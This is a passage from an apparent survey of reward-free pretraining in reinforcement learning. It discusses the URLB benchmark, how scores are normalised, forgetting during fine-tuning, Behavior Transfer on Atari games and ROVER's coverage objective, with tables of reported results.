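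The skills were safe enough for hardware largely because Cathomen and colleagues added hand-written rewards. A "style" reward encouraged a stable posture, and penalties discouraged high torques and joint speeds. The style reward cut the share of steps in which the robot's thighs made unwanted contact from 4% to 0.03%, and it also helped the robot follow its skill inputs more accurately. These results are averages over five simulated runs.

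When Cathomen and colleagues kept one skill for a whole training episode, the robot tended to continue with its first behaviour even after they changed the skill input. They suspect that the policy had learned to infer the skill from the robot's current state. Drawing new skills during each episode fixed the problem.

The method did not extend to more complicated behaviour. The robot seldom learned to walk to a box and then push it, and when it did push, it often rammed the box. It explored a space with obstacles but did not learn to avoid them. It also failed to learn to lift each foot on request.

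Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, trained a real Unitree A1 robot without simulation, using five hours of its own experience. Their system, URSA, keeps a list of up to 4,096 skills. When the list is full and the robot does something new, URSA drops the entry most similar to another, so the list becomes more varied over time. One policy has to perform all these skills, so the list records what to practise but does not store the movements.

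In URSA, Grillotti and colleagues rewarded the robot for moving forward and defined by hand which positions were safe, so it is not an example of learning without a task reward. A person also had to bring the robot back whenever it left its training area. But the experiment shows a use for keeping many behaviours, because after damage to a leg, the robot could try different skills until it found one that still worked. URSA beat the other methods in three of five damage tests on the real robot, and in one run the robot recovered from a damaged back leg within eight attempts.

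### Which results rest on one run

| Result | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The arm lifts a cube and the humanoid walks, in Groth and colleagues | One run per robot, with 20 tests of each saved copy |
| The humanoid sits, leaps and balances on one foot, in the same work | One run, on video |
| Saved copies speed up learning to lift | Five runs |
| C-TeC covers more than RND, ICM and APT, in Mohamed and colleagues | Five runs |
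| The humanoid jumps the maze wall | Pictures and video of separate test episodes |
| The style reward reduces unwanted contacts, in Cathomen and colleagues | Five runs in simulation |
| The ANYmal-D combines skills on request | Demonstrations on the real robot |
| The real A1 performs skills learned in simulation, in Cui and colleagues | Pictures |
| The real A1 copes with damage, in Grillotti and colleagues | Two runs |

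Most of the results with five runs are average scores, which can be steady even when the runs produce different behaviours. Two humanoids could cover the same number of positions, one by jumping over the wall and the other by searching the maze thoroughly. Counting the training runs that produced the jump would show this difference.

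## Setting up a fair test of transfer, and what fine-tuning achieves

Learning to walk without a task reward helps with a later task only if the agent then learns that task faster or better than one that starts from random weights. To measure this, the agent first pretrains on an intrinsic reward, then continues training the same networks with the task's extrinsic reward, which is called fine-tuning. Several other experiments look similar but measure different things.

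### Four tests that are easy to confuse

| Test | Reward in practice | Reward in the test | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score during reward-free training | Intrinsic | None, researchers just read the hidden score | Curiosity and the task favour similar behaviour |
| Curiosity on a new level | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Practice helps the agent explore elsewhere |
| Combined rewards | No separate practice | Intrinsic plus extrinsic | Curiosity helps the agent find a rare reward |
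| Transfer proper | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Practice without a task makes a task easier to learn |

Burda and colleagues ran all of these except transfer proper. Their Atari results are scores during reward-free training. The curious Breakout agent scored well, for example, but they didn't then test it on a new task, so the result doesn't show whether its skill is useful for other tasks.

In the test on new levels, agents trained by curiosity on Level 1-1 of *Super Mario Bros.*, then moved to another level and continued with curiosity as the only reward. Comparison agents trained on the new level from scratch. Practice on Level 1-1 helped a lot on Level 1-2, which has different enemies and a different layout but the same blue daytime background. This was true with both random and inverse-dynamics features. Practice helped less on Level 1-3, which has a night-time colour scheme, and only with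 inverse-dynamics features.

One possible explanation is that a frozen random network produces unfamiliar features for every night-time image, so the forward model makes large errors everywhere and the reward is no longer higher at new obstacles. Inverse-dynamics features mainly encode information that helps identify Mario's last move, so they depend less on the colour of the sky. But the levels differ in more than colour, and Burda and colleagues say the finding needs checking in many more environments.

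One experiment combined a task reward with a curiosity reward in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a task reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. With this reward alone, PPO never found the goal in any trial, so it had nothing to learn from. With curiosity added, the agent usually learned to reach the goal every time. A second experiment added curiosity in five Atari games with sparse rewards, and the score rose in four of them. It multiplied the curiosity reward by 0.01 and did not tune this weight. In both experiments the task reward was available from the first step, so neither shows that an agent can practise without it first and benefit later.

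### The Unsupervised RL Benchmark

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), which Laskin and colleagues released in 2021, tests transfer directly. It uses three simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, with four tasks each. The walker, a two-legged robot that moves only in a vertical plane, has to stand, walk, run or flip. The quadruped has to stand, walk, run or jump. The Jaco arm has to reach a position at the top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right.

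The procedure for each body is as follows:

1. Train an agent for 2 million steps on an intrinsic reward, and save copies after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps.
2. For each of the body's four tasks, start a new agent from a saved copy of the networks, including the value function, and empty its memory of past experience.
3. Train this agent for 100,000 steps on the task's reward and record its score.
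4. Compare it with an agent that trained on the task for 100,000 steps from random weights, and with a reference agent that trained on it for 2 million steps.

Laskin and colleagues tested eight methods: ICM, RND, disagreement, APT, ProtoRL, DIAYN, SMM and APS. The last two combine coverage with skills. Some agents received the robot's exact state and others received images. They ran every combination with ten random seeds, for a total of nearly 8,000 fine-tuning runs.

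### Normalised return and gain over scratch

Because a raw score such as 480 is hard to interpret unless you know what a good score would be, URLB reports normalised return, which is the agent's score divided by the reference agent's score on the same task.

Suppose the reference agent scores 800 on a task. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, a pretrained agent scores 480, while an agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps scores 320. Their normalised returns are 480/800 = 60% and 320/800 = 40%. The gain from pretraining is 20 percentage points, but a researcher could also describe it as a 50% improvement, because 480 is one and a half times 320.

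Now suppose the reference agent also scores 800 on an easier task, where the pretrained agent scores 760 and the scratch agent 720. The pretrained agent's normalised return is 95%, far higher than before, but pretraining has added only 5 percentage points. A high normalised return can mean only that the task is easy, so it should be reported alongside the scratch agent's result.

Some papers subtract the score of a random policy first. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this version:

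normalised score = (score − random score) / (reference score − random score)

If random actions score 160 on the first task, subtracting that score gives the pretrained agent 320/640 = 50% and the scratch agent 160/640 = 25%. The gain is now 25 percentage points instead of 20, although the agents' behaviour is the same. Subtracting matters most when the random score is far from zero. For example, *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* lists a random score of about −289 on the simulated runner HalfCheetah.

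### What the benchmark found

The best methods reached a normalised return of 40–70%. Laskin and colleagues would consider the benchmark solved if an agent came close to 100% after its 100,000 steps, but none of the eight methods did so on most tasks. When agents received the exact state, starting from random weights was competitive with most pretraining methods. Pretraining helped more with images, probably because the agent also has to learn to extract useful information from them. Most methods still did much worse from images than from states, typically losing 20–50%.

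These averages hide large differences between bodies. The table gives raw scores after 2 million steps of pretraining and 100,000 of fine-tuning. These scores can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Task | Input | Scratch | ICM | Disagreement | RND | APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | States | 748 | 713 | 782 | 828 | 759 |
| Quadruped, walk | States | 229 | 143 | 721 | 826 | 434 |
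| Arm, bottom left | States | 72 | 106 | 134 | 101 | 88 |
| Walker, walk | Images | 141 | 274 | 424 | 321 | 35 |
| Quadruped, walk | Images | 151 | 231 | 145 | 294 | 122 |
| Arm, bottom left | Images | 23 | 72 | 106 | 39 | 0 |

Even without pretraining, the walker quickly learns to walk from states, which leaves little to gain. RND beat scratch by 80 points, but that lead is not much larger than the uncertainty, since the standard errors are 29 and 47. On the quadruped, RND more than tripled the scratch score, while ICM scored below it. APT roughly doubled the quadruped's score from states, but its pretrained agents did worse than scratch on all three tasks from images. Whether pretraining helps on URLB therefore depends heavily on the method, the body and the input.

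The best method is also less clear than the paper's text suggests. Laskin and colleagues name APT and ProtoRL as the leading methods when learning from states, but in their detailed results, RND and disagreement both beat APT on all four quadruped tasks after 2 million steps.

Longer pretraining did not reliably improve performance. Laskin and colleagues plotted performance against the length of pretraining in 18 cases, one for each combination of three families of methods, three bodies and two kinds of input. In 9 of them, performance stayed flat or got worse with more pretraining. The effect also differed between individual methods. For walking with the quadruped from states, RND's score after fine-tuning rose from 229 with 100,000 steps of pretraining to 826 with 2 million, while ICM's fell from 185 to 143. A curious agent keeps changing its behaviour, so the last saved copy may be a poor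 starting point. Laskin and colleagues considered this possibly the biggest drawback of the methods they tested.

The skill-based methods did worst overall. Laskin and colleagues suspect that these methods had too few skills, as DIAYN had only 16. A few skills may be enough in benchmarks that reset after a fall, but in URLB the robot can stay down, so the easiest skills to tell apart are probably different ways of lying on the ground. The poor results may not apply to every reward for control over the environment. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) reports that pretraining on a discounted form of empowerment helped agents learn a variety of later tasks faster.

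The 2021 URLB results show what happens when an agent continues training the same policy and value function. Agents that keep a learned world model as well as a policy have since scored higher on URLB, so the 2021 results are not a limit on what reward-free practice can achieve.

### How early updates erase pretrained behaviour

Catastrophic forgetting is a particular problem when fine-tuning a reinforcement learning agent, because the agent trains on the states it visits, and at first these may cover only a small part of the task. When developers fine-tune an image classifier, they can mix all kinds of images in every batch, so the classifier trains on each kind regularly.

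Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, give the example of a robot that can pick up and place objects but cannot open drawers. Its new task is to open a drawer and then move an object. Early in fine-tuning, the robot never gets the drawer open, so it trains only on that part of the task. By the time it succeeds, it has forgotten how to handle objects and has to relearn it.

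The researchers tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall, all in one episode. The pretrained policy could already do the last two stages, but ordinary fine-tuning performed almost the same as training from scratch. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they pretrained an agent on the game from Room 7 onwards and then had it play from the start. The agent took about 20 million steps to reach Room 7, and by then it had lost much of its ability to get through that room.

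A pretrained agent can also lose skills when it starts out fairly good at the whole task. In the dungeon game NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned a policy that had learned by imitating a rule-based program and scored over 5,000 points. Its small mistakes added up, so it rarely left the first level. Fine-tuning therefore mostly trained it on that level, and its score fell and did not recover.

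The researchers could prevent much of this damage by making the agent rehearse. One remedy, behavioural cloning, stores states from pretraining and adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = average over stored states s of KL(π*(s) || π(s))

Here π* is the pretrained policy, π is the current one, and KL measures how much their action probabilities differ. With this penalty, the robot arm completed all four stages 80% of the time. A related method, kickstarting, applies the penalty to the states the agent currently visits. It doubled the NetHack score to over 10,000, but failed on the robot and *Montezuma's Revenge* tasks, where it made the agent copy a policy that couldn't handle the early states.

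These policies came from imitation or from training with task rewards, so the remedies may be less suitable after curiosity training. A penalty for changing a policy is useful only if the policy is worth keeping. A curiosity-trained policy could move around a room well but also habitually throw objects out of reach. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that their methods can hinder learning when the pretrained policy is poor, and that it may be hard to tell which parts to preserve.

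URLB itself provides more direct evidence. *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) argues that agents unlearn useful exploration early in fine-tuning. Its agent searches its memory for relevant past experience at every step and receives a summary as an extra input. Combined with RND, this method reached 86% of the reference score. That figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of results, so it isn't directly comparable with the 40–70% in the original study. The agent also used its memory during pretraining, so better pretraining may explain part of the improvement.

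Another way to protect pretrained behaviour is to keep the old policy as a separate guide to exploration instead of overwriting it.

### Why a pretrained value function may not help

URLB copies the value function as well as the policy, but after curiosity training that function predicts future curiosity reward. It may assign a high value to an odd pose that is useless for walking, and fine-tuning will then push the policy towards that pose until the task reward has corrected the estimate. Starting with a new, random value function avoids this bias, but at first the policy is trained on arbitrary estimates.

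Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, studied a more favourable case. They trained a policy to imitate demonstrations on six simulated robot-arm tasks, then fine-tuned it with a Q-function, which estimates the return from taking a particular action in a particular state. The Q-function was either random or pretrained on the same demonstrations. The demonstrations came with the task's own reward, so both phases had the same goal. Pretraining the Q-function still gave little or no benefit. It slowed learning on several tasks, and any early lead it provided disappeared as training continued.

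The main problem, they argue, is that the Q-function learns the value of actions under the pretrained policy, while fine-tuning needs their value under the better policy the agent will eventually have. As in the paddle game, values estimated accurately for a weak policy are poor estimates once the policy improves. The mismatch remained even when the pretrained policy succeeded almost every time, and three methods for improving the Q-function on stored data did not remove it. Filling the agent's memory with attempts by several different policies before fine-tuning raised performance by an average of 26% over ordinary Q-function pretraining.

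A curiosity-trained value function has this problem and also predicts the wrong reward, so there is even less reason to expect it to help. But the evidence is indirect, because Dong and colleagues did not test curiosity. Their main algorithm also used the Q-function to train a separate network that slightly corrected the pretrained policy's actions, which probably limits the harm a random Q-function can do. In URLB, the value function trains the policy directly, so replacing it with a random one might be riskier. Fine-tuning the same pretrained policy twice, once with the curiosity-trained value function and once with a random one, would test this.

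### Design choices that decide the result

URLB changes the reward but keeps the same body and physics. A new environment is a harder test, and how much harder depends on what changes. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, distinguish variations of one task, such as running with more friction, from distinct tasks, such as picking up cups and pushing buttons. They pretrained a robot arm on ten tasks, using rewards and demonstrations, then fine-tuned it on an eleventh without demonstrations. It did much better than an arm trained from scratch. Fine-tuning can therefore carry skills over to new tasks, but an unlabelled environment doesn't provide the task rewards and demonstrations used in this pretraining.

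*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) tested reward-free pretraining on new tasks with new rules. The environments were small grid worlds where the agent had to find objects, and sometimes combine them, to reach its goal. During pretraining, the agent set its own goals, and the system chose those the agent was expected to fail between 10% and 90% of the time. The agent kept a memory of earlier attempts at the same goal, so it learned to improve over several episodes.

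Pappalardo then fine-tuned the agent on 2,048 environments held back from pretraining. Throughout 1 billion steps of fine-tuning, it stayed ahead of agents trained from scratch. DIAYN pretraining gave only a slight, short-lived early advantage in some of the environments. In a separate test of quick adaptation, the agent that set its own goals kept improving with more pretraining, while DIAYN's results stalled or declined. Pretraining can therefore have a lasting effect on new tasks, although the designer helped this method by giving the goal system access to the full state of the world during pretraining. The designer also chose how to define goals, and the agent adapted better when they were defined by the number of each kind of object instead of the exact layout of the grid.

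Researchers also have to decide whether the agent can compute the new reward on stored data. If the task is to reach a known position, a program can search the pretraining data and mark the moments when the agent was there. The agent can then learn from that data before it takes another step. If the reward comes only from the environment, the agent has to reach the goal again, so its current behaviour matters more than what it saw in pretraining.

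Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, show how different these can be. In simple grid worlds, agents trained with RND, APT and other methods visited many areas over the course of pretraining, but the policies they had at a given moment often stayed in one area. The researchers' own method, ROVER, trains a single policy to spread its time evenly by minimising

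J = Σ d(s)²

where d(s) is the share of discounted time spent in state s. With four rooms and equal time in each, J is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If the policy spends 97% of its time in one room and 1% in each of the others, J is about 0.94. After pretraining, ROVER's policy could cover the whole grid again in roughly a tenth of the steps that it had first needed. For agents that no longer visit most of the grid, a test that allows stored data could give a much better result than one that does not.

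Counting pretraining steps can reverse a comparison. URLB's main results count only the 100,000 steps with a task reward. With pretraining included, a pretrained agent uses 2.1 million steps to reach perhaps 70% of the score that the reference agent reaches in 2 million. For a single task, training on it from the start would have been better. Leaving out the pretraining makes sense if steps without a reward take negligible effort compared with steps that have one, for example because a person must judge each attempt to provide the reward.

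Pretraining can also save enough steps over many tasks to make up for the steps it takes, as Pratticò and colleagues point out. If it takes 2 million steps and saves 400,000 on each later task, it makes up for them after five tasks, provided that all five can start from the same pretrained agent. The count of pretraining steps should include everything the method needs. In Pappalardo's results on adaptation, for example, the reported count leaves out the steps of a second agent that searched for goals, which added another 25%.

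The result also depends on how good the scratch agent is. It should have the same network, learning algorithm, number of task steps and amount of tuning as the pretrained agent. Laskin and colleagues searched for the best settings for each intrinsic reward but reused the underlying learning algorithm's settings from earlier work, which may have given the pretrained agents a small advantage. When rewards are sparse, a scratch agent without any exploration bonus may never find the goal, as in the nine-room maze, and any method that reaches it even once will then look impressive. Pappalardo therefore also compared the pretrained agent with a scratch agent that used RND during the task. Beating that agent is better evidence that the earlier practice helped, because curiosity was available to both.

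## Using pretrained behaviour to explore a new task

Fine-tuning changes the pretrained policy, so the agent can lose a useful behaviour before the task rewards it. A researcher can instead freeze the pretrained policy, train a new one alongside it and let the pretrained policy act part of the time. The robot arm that learned to lift a cube used five saved policies in this way.

Pretrained behaviour helps exploration most when the reward lies at the end of a long route. Suppose an agent with four possible moves needs 20 correct ones in a row to reach a key. If it moves at random, it succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. A pretrained policy that makes each correct move with a probability of 0.9 succeeds 12% of the time. Once the learner has reached the key a few times, it can use the reward to learn the route.

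### How the old policy and the new learner share control

In *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues (2021) call their version of this idea Behavior Transfer. They first trained an agent on each of 57 Atari games with the Never Give Up reward, which combines novelty within an episode with novelty over the agent's lifetime. This phase lasted 16 billion frames, compared with 1 billion in similar earlier work. They then froze the policy and trained a new network on the game's score for up to 5 billion frames.

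The new learner, R2D2, estimates a Q-value for every action and usually takes the action with the highest one. It can learn from moves that another policy chose, so everything the old policy does is also training data. The old policy gets control in two ways:

- During a "flight", it chooses every action for a stretch of the game. At the start of each episode, the program draws the chance of starting a flight at any step, which is between 0 and 10%. The chance that a flight lasts n steps is proportional to 1/n². About 61% of flights therefore last a single step, but 6% last at least 10 steps and 0.6% last at least 100.
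- The learner also has one extra action alongside the joystick moves, which lets the old policy choose the current step. The learner estimates a Q-value for this option as it does for any other.

Flights start regardless of the Q-values, so they can take the agent to places where it has never found a reward. But apart from occasional random choices, the learner picks the extra action only where its estimates favour it. Each time the old policy acts, the learner also trains on the old policy's joystick move, and so learns to make that move itself. Evaluation has no flights but keeps the extra action, so the finished agent may still depend on the old policy.

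*Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* (2026) describes a different schedule, Jump-Start RL, in which a guide policy initially plays the first 90% of each training episode and the learner plays the rest. The learner takes over more of the episode whenever the pair's success rate stops improving, until it plays alone. This schedule suits a guide that can already get close to the goal. Behavior Transfer doesn't require such a guide, but Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the old policy will do something meaningful from any state where a flight begins.

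### Scores before the game's rewards appeared

The table shows the pretrained policies' scores before they received any reward from the game. On this scale, 0 is the score of random play and 100 is the score of a human player.

| Reward in pretraining | Median score | Games above random | Games at human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same positive reward at every step | 3.5 | 46 of 57 | 5 of 57 |
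| RND | 40.9 | 47 of 57 | 16 of 57 |
| Never Give Up | 81.7 | 52 of 57 | 27 of 57 |

Rewards that are never negative, such as RND and Never Give Up, can reward an agent just for staying alive. The constant reward is a control for this effect. With it, agents beat random play in almost as many games as they did with RND, but they rarely reached human-level scores.

On a set of 47 games, the constant-reward agent beat random play in 39, while Campos and colleagues list 34 and 36 for the two versions of the 2018 curiosity agent. The comparison is uneven because the constant-reward agent used a different algorithm and had a very long training run. Still, beating random play in most games is weak evidence that an agent has learned something beyond survival.

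### Scores after the game's rewards appeared

The next table gives median scores after 5 billion frames of training on the game's score. Rewards are difficult to find in the six hard games, which include *Montezuma's Revenge*.

| Method | All 57 games | Six hard games |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 490 | 32 |
| From scratch, with repeated random actions | 418 | 104 |
| Behavior Transfer from RND | 572 | 145 |
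| Behavior Transfer from Never Give Up | 539 | 193 |
| Fine-tuning the Never Give Up network | 508 | 105 |
| Copying that network except its output layers | 669 | 109 |
| The same, plus Behavior Transfer | 626 | 200 |

The agent in the second row sometimes repeats one random action for many steps. Its score on the hard games shows that persistence alone accounts for part of the gain. In *Venture*, for example, repeating random actions raised the score from 0 to 1,834, and Behavior Transfer reached 2,111. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, repeating actions made no difference. Behavior Transfer raised the score there from 1,478 to 12,087, while fine-tuning the same pretrained policy raised it only to 2,500. None of the methods scored in *Pitfall*.

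Across all 57 games, the best method copied the layers that process the image and remember recent events, but started with random output layers, so it didn't inherit the old network's behaviour. Campos and colleagues suggest that this is safer when the old policy doesn't suit the task. In Seaquest, an agent trained from scratch scored about 189,000. This method raised the score to 630,000, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 32,000 and Behavior Transfer lowered it to 87,000. Scores varied widely between runs, but the old network's features seem to have been much more useful in this game than its behaviour.

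The medians also don't show how often the old policy lowered scores. With the Never Give Up policy, Behavior Transfer had a higher average score than training from scratch in 26 games and a lower one in 31, though many of the differences were tiny. The score fell sharply in James Bond, from 6,056 to 1,485, and in Time Pilot, from about 140,000 to 45,000.

In tests on 12 games, the median score was 196 from scratch, 224 with only one way of sharing control (either flights or the extra action), and 368 with both. In *James Bond*, flights alone scored 1,615 and the extra action alone scored 3,962, so flights probably did most of the harm. But flights were more useful in *Montezuma's Revenge*, scoring 11,152 against 6,433 for the extra action. The learner used the extra action most often early in training and less as it improved, probably because the old policy wanders between rewards and the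 learner eventually finds quicker routes.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, longer pretraining improved the result after transfer even when it didn't raise the policy's score beforehand. That earlier score is therefore a poor guide to when to stop pretraining. In Pong, where rewards are frequent, the length of pretraining didn't affect the final score.

The main comparison leaves out a new learner that receives the Never Give Up reward alongside the game's score from the start. The results therefore show that pretrained behaviour can beat simple random exploration, but not that it beats using a curiosity reward during the task. Campos and colleagues ran each setting three times and did not release their code, which depended on private software.

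### When the old behaviour earns a negative score

Behavior Transfer might have worked only because exploring an Atari game usually earns points. To check this, Campos and colleagues changed the scoring in two games and reused the same pretrained policies. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent earned points only for eating vulnerable ghosts, and in a harder version it lost 10 points for each dot it ate. In Hero, it earned 1,000 points for rescuing a miner, and in the harder version it lost 300 points for blowing up a wall.

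| Task | Old policy alone | From scratch | Fine-tuning | Behavior Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat ghosts, dots are free | 146 | 8,375 | 8,356 | 8,789 |
| Eat ghosts, dots cost 10 | −898 | 2,836 | 1,891 | 7,868 |
| Rescue miners, walls are free | 1,351 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,665 |
| Rescue miners, walls cost 300 | −1,473 | 2,677 | 700 | 3,547 |

The old policy lost points in both harder versions, yet it helped the new learner most in one of them, the harder Ms. Pac-Man. A learner that starts from scratch there loses points for crossing the maze, so it soon becomes less likely to go far enough to catch ghosts. The old policy is frozen, so it keeps crossing the maze despite the penalties. When it happens to eat four ghosts in a row, the learner gains 3,000 points, enough to offset the penalties for 300 dots. Fine-tuning loses this advantage because the penalties change the policy that does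 the exploring.

With the normal scoring, Behavior Transfer did about as well as training from scratch in both games. Each task uses the same game the policy was pretrained in, so the tasks test transfer to new rewards but not to new environments.

### Training one policy to cover the whole space

A frozen policy is useful only if it still explores when pretraining ends. That is the purpose of ROVER, the method with which Pratticò and colleagues train a single policy to spread its time evenly. Its objective uses the policy's discounted occupancy of each state x:

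d(x) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(the agent is in x at step t)

ROVER minimises J = Σ d(x)², which is the chance that the agent is in the same state at two randomly chosen moments. With four states, J ranges from 0.25, when the agent spends equal time in each, to 1, when it stays in one. 1/J can be read as the number of states the policy effectively uses.

With images, exact states are no longer a practical unit, so ROVER learns features φ and minimises the squared length of their average:

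J = ||Σ d(x) φ(x)||²

If every state has its own separate feature, this equals the sum above. If two of the four states have identical features, they count as one. Spending equal time in all four states then gives 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375, and the policy can improve this to 0.333 by dividing its time equally between the three situations it can tell apart. What counts as even coverage therefore depends on the learned features.

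Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and store what happens.
2. Train the features so that the current state and action predict the features of the next state.
3. Fit a linear model of how each action changes the features.
4. Use the model to calculate the occupancy of possible policies without running them, and adjust the policy to lower J.

### Why ROVER needs a sink state

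ROVER's model predicts features close to zero for an action unlike anything in its data. This is a problem because a vector of zeros has no length and so adds nothing to J. Suppose a policy spends half its time spread evenly over four known states and the other half in unknown states. The known states contribute 4 × 0.125² = 0.0625 to J, and the unknown ones contribute nothing. The policy therefore seems much better than one that covers the four known states evenly, although where it goes half the time is unknown.

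Pratticò and colleagues therefore add an imaginary "sink" state, to which the model assigns all the time it cannot account for. If m is the share of time in the sink, the objective becomes:

J = (squared length for the known states) + ε²m²

With ε = 1, the policy in the example incurs an extra penalty of 0.25, for a total of 0.3125, so staying in the known states is better. With ε = 0.1, the extra penalty is only 0.0025, so exploring is still worthwhile. A smaller ε therefore makes the policy enter unknown states more readily.

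In one demonstration, the model trained only on the latest batch of experience. Without the sink, rooms the agent had already explored dropped out of the data and became "unknown" again, so the policy kept going back and forth among the first few rooms. With the sink, it reached new rooms and kept visiting the old ones.

In a five-room world, setting ε to 0 worked about as well as small positive values when the model trained on large batches of past experience. With smaller batches, 0.001 worked best. A value of 10 prevented the agent from exploring effectively. The sink probably matters most when the model trains on only a fraction of the agent's experience, which is likely in larger environments.

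### ROVER's navigation results

The test worlds had about 100 to 130 states and four possible moves. Most consisted of rooms joined by narrow corridors. After pretraining, Pratticò and colleagues gave the agent a reward of −1 per step until it reached a goal. They initialized an ordinary learner with the pretrained policy, whereas Behavior Transfer kept the policy frozen. These experiments therefore test whether ROVER produces a policy that is a useful starting point for learning.

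In a two-room world, pretraining with ROVER gave the learner a better start than random weights or pretraining with RND, APT or two other methods. In a five-room world, a learner without pretraining did much worse as the goal moved from the first room to the fifth, but the distance made little difference after ROVER pretraining. These results are averages of five runs. ROVER also helped when the agent learned from images, but in that case the agent inherited trained image features as well as a policy.

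The advantage depended on the reward being hard to find. When the researchers rewarded the agent according to its distance from the goal, the pretrained policy gave no significant advantage in the version with exact states. With images, pretraining still sped up learning, probably because of the pretrained features.

Pretraining took about 2,800 steps in a world with 43 states and 10,800 in one with 153, or roughly 70 steps per state. Pratticò and colleagues treat this as the number of pretraining steps per task, which assumes that every state will eventually be a goal. But even for a single task, pretraining takes relatively few steps. In the five-room world it took 7,800, while an agent without pretraining was still doing badly on goals in the two farthest rooms after 50,000.

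When trained only on ROVER's stored experience, a cautious algorithm found a near-optimal route to the fifth room. The same algorithm failed with data from every other method. With a less cautious algorithm, data from a skill-based method gave better results than ROVER's for the distant goals. The choice of algorithm can therefore change which pretraining method looks best.

The evidence comes only from small worlds that the researchers built to expose this particular failure. They have not tested ROVER with continuous actions, such as a robot's joint movements, or on larger benchmarks.

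### Exploring environments the agent has not seen

A policy that has memorised the way through one building may be useless in another, so an agent needs habits that work in both. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, trained one exploration policy across many environments with the reward:

r = 1 / (N(s′) + N(c))

N(s′) counts visits to the new state, and N(c) counts how many times the agent has seen the same change to the environment. Picking up a key for the first time earns 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, while bumping into a wall for the thousandth time earns almost nothing. The counts reset at random moments so that the reward doesn't eventually disappear.

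In a new environment, the agent keeps the old policy frozen and adds its action scores to those of a new policy. Suppose the old policy scores picking up a key 2 points higher than walking past it, and the new policy scores both equally. The agent then picks up the key 88% of the time. If keys turn out to be useless and the new policy learns to subtract 3 points from picking them up, this falls to 27%. The new policy can therefore override the old one without changing it. Parisi and colleagues report that the method matched or beat earlier ones in several unseen environments, and they suggest fading out the old policy if it conflicts with the task.

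An agent can also explore only when it is unsure how to act. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), several policies trained on a task reward vote on each action. If they disagree, the agent takes its next action from a policy trained to visit a wide range of states. This worked well on new levels in ProcGen, a set of games with automatically generated levels. One possible reason is that an exploration policy doesn't encode where the rewards were in the training levels, so less of what it learned is wrong in new ones. The paper warns that such exploration needs limits wherever a wrong action could be disastrous.

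Pappalardo's agent, which practised on goals it set itself, has no separate exploration policy. One network learns both to search for a goal and to exploit what it finds. The network isn't given the goal, so it has to infer it from recent observations, actions and rewards.

The system chooses practice goals by the agent's predicted failure rate over its last five attempts at a goal, after it has had time to adapt. A goal that takes several attempts to work out can therefore stay in training, whereas a measure based on the first attempt might reject it as too hard. Each attempt ends when the agent succeeds, so the method does rely on an episode-end signal, though the agent's own goals determine when the signal comes.

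Pappalardo kept 100,000 combinations of goals, rules and objects out of pretraining and tested each trained agent on a sample of 16,384 of them. The grid size and number of rooms were the same as before. Within 20 attempts, the agent reached more than twice as many goals as random actions or DIAYN. Its average return rose by up to three times over 30 attempts without any change to its weights. But in two of the three sets, it earned nothing on 60% of the tasks.

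Another test also used new layouts. The table shows average returns after 20 attempts at adapting, for agents whose practice goals specified either the number of each kind of object or the exact arrangement of the grid.

| New task | Random actions | Object-count goals | Exact-arrangement goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
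| Use a key to get through a door, large grid | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Cross a large empty room | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Reach a goal in a locked room | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

These environments were new to the agent but came from the same family of grid worlds, with familiar kinds of objects and actions. The practice goals also affected what transferred. Goals based on object counts probably encouraged the agent to interact with objects, while goals based on exact arrangements, which include the agent's position, gave it more practice at reaching particular places.

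An agent that can't tell which environment it is in may learn a compromise that suits none of them. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found this in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, where a simulated humanoid had to imitate recorded movements. Its error rose from 117 to 133 when it trained across a range of winds and gravity strengths instead of a single setting. Adding a network that inferred the conditions from recent experience reduced the error to 122. In conditions outside the training range, the network reduced the error only slightly, from 152 to 146.

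### Deciding whether to reuse behaviour

Pretrained behaviour is most likely to help when rewards are rare, the route to them is long, and the new task is set somewhere the pretrained policy can still move around competently. It is likely to waste steps when frequent rewards already guide the learner, as in Pong or ROVER's distance-based task. It can also do harm if the pretrained policy takes over when the task needs precise play, or in places where a mistake has serious consequences.

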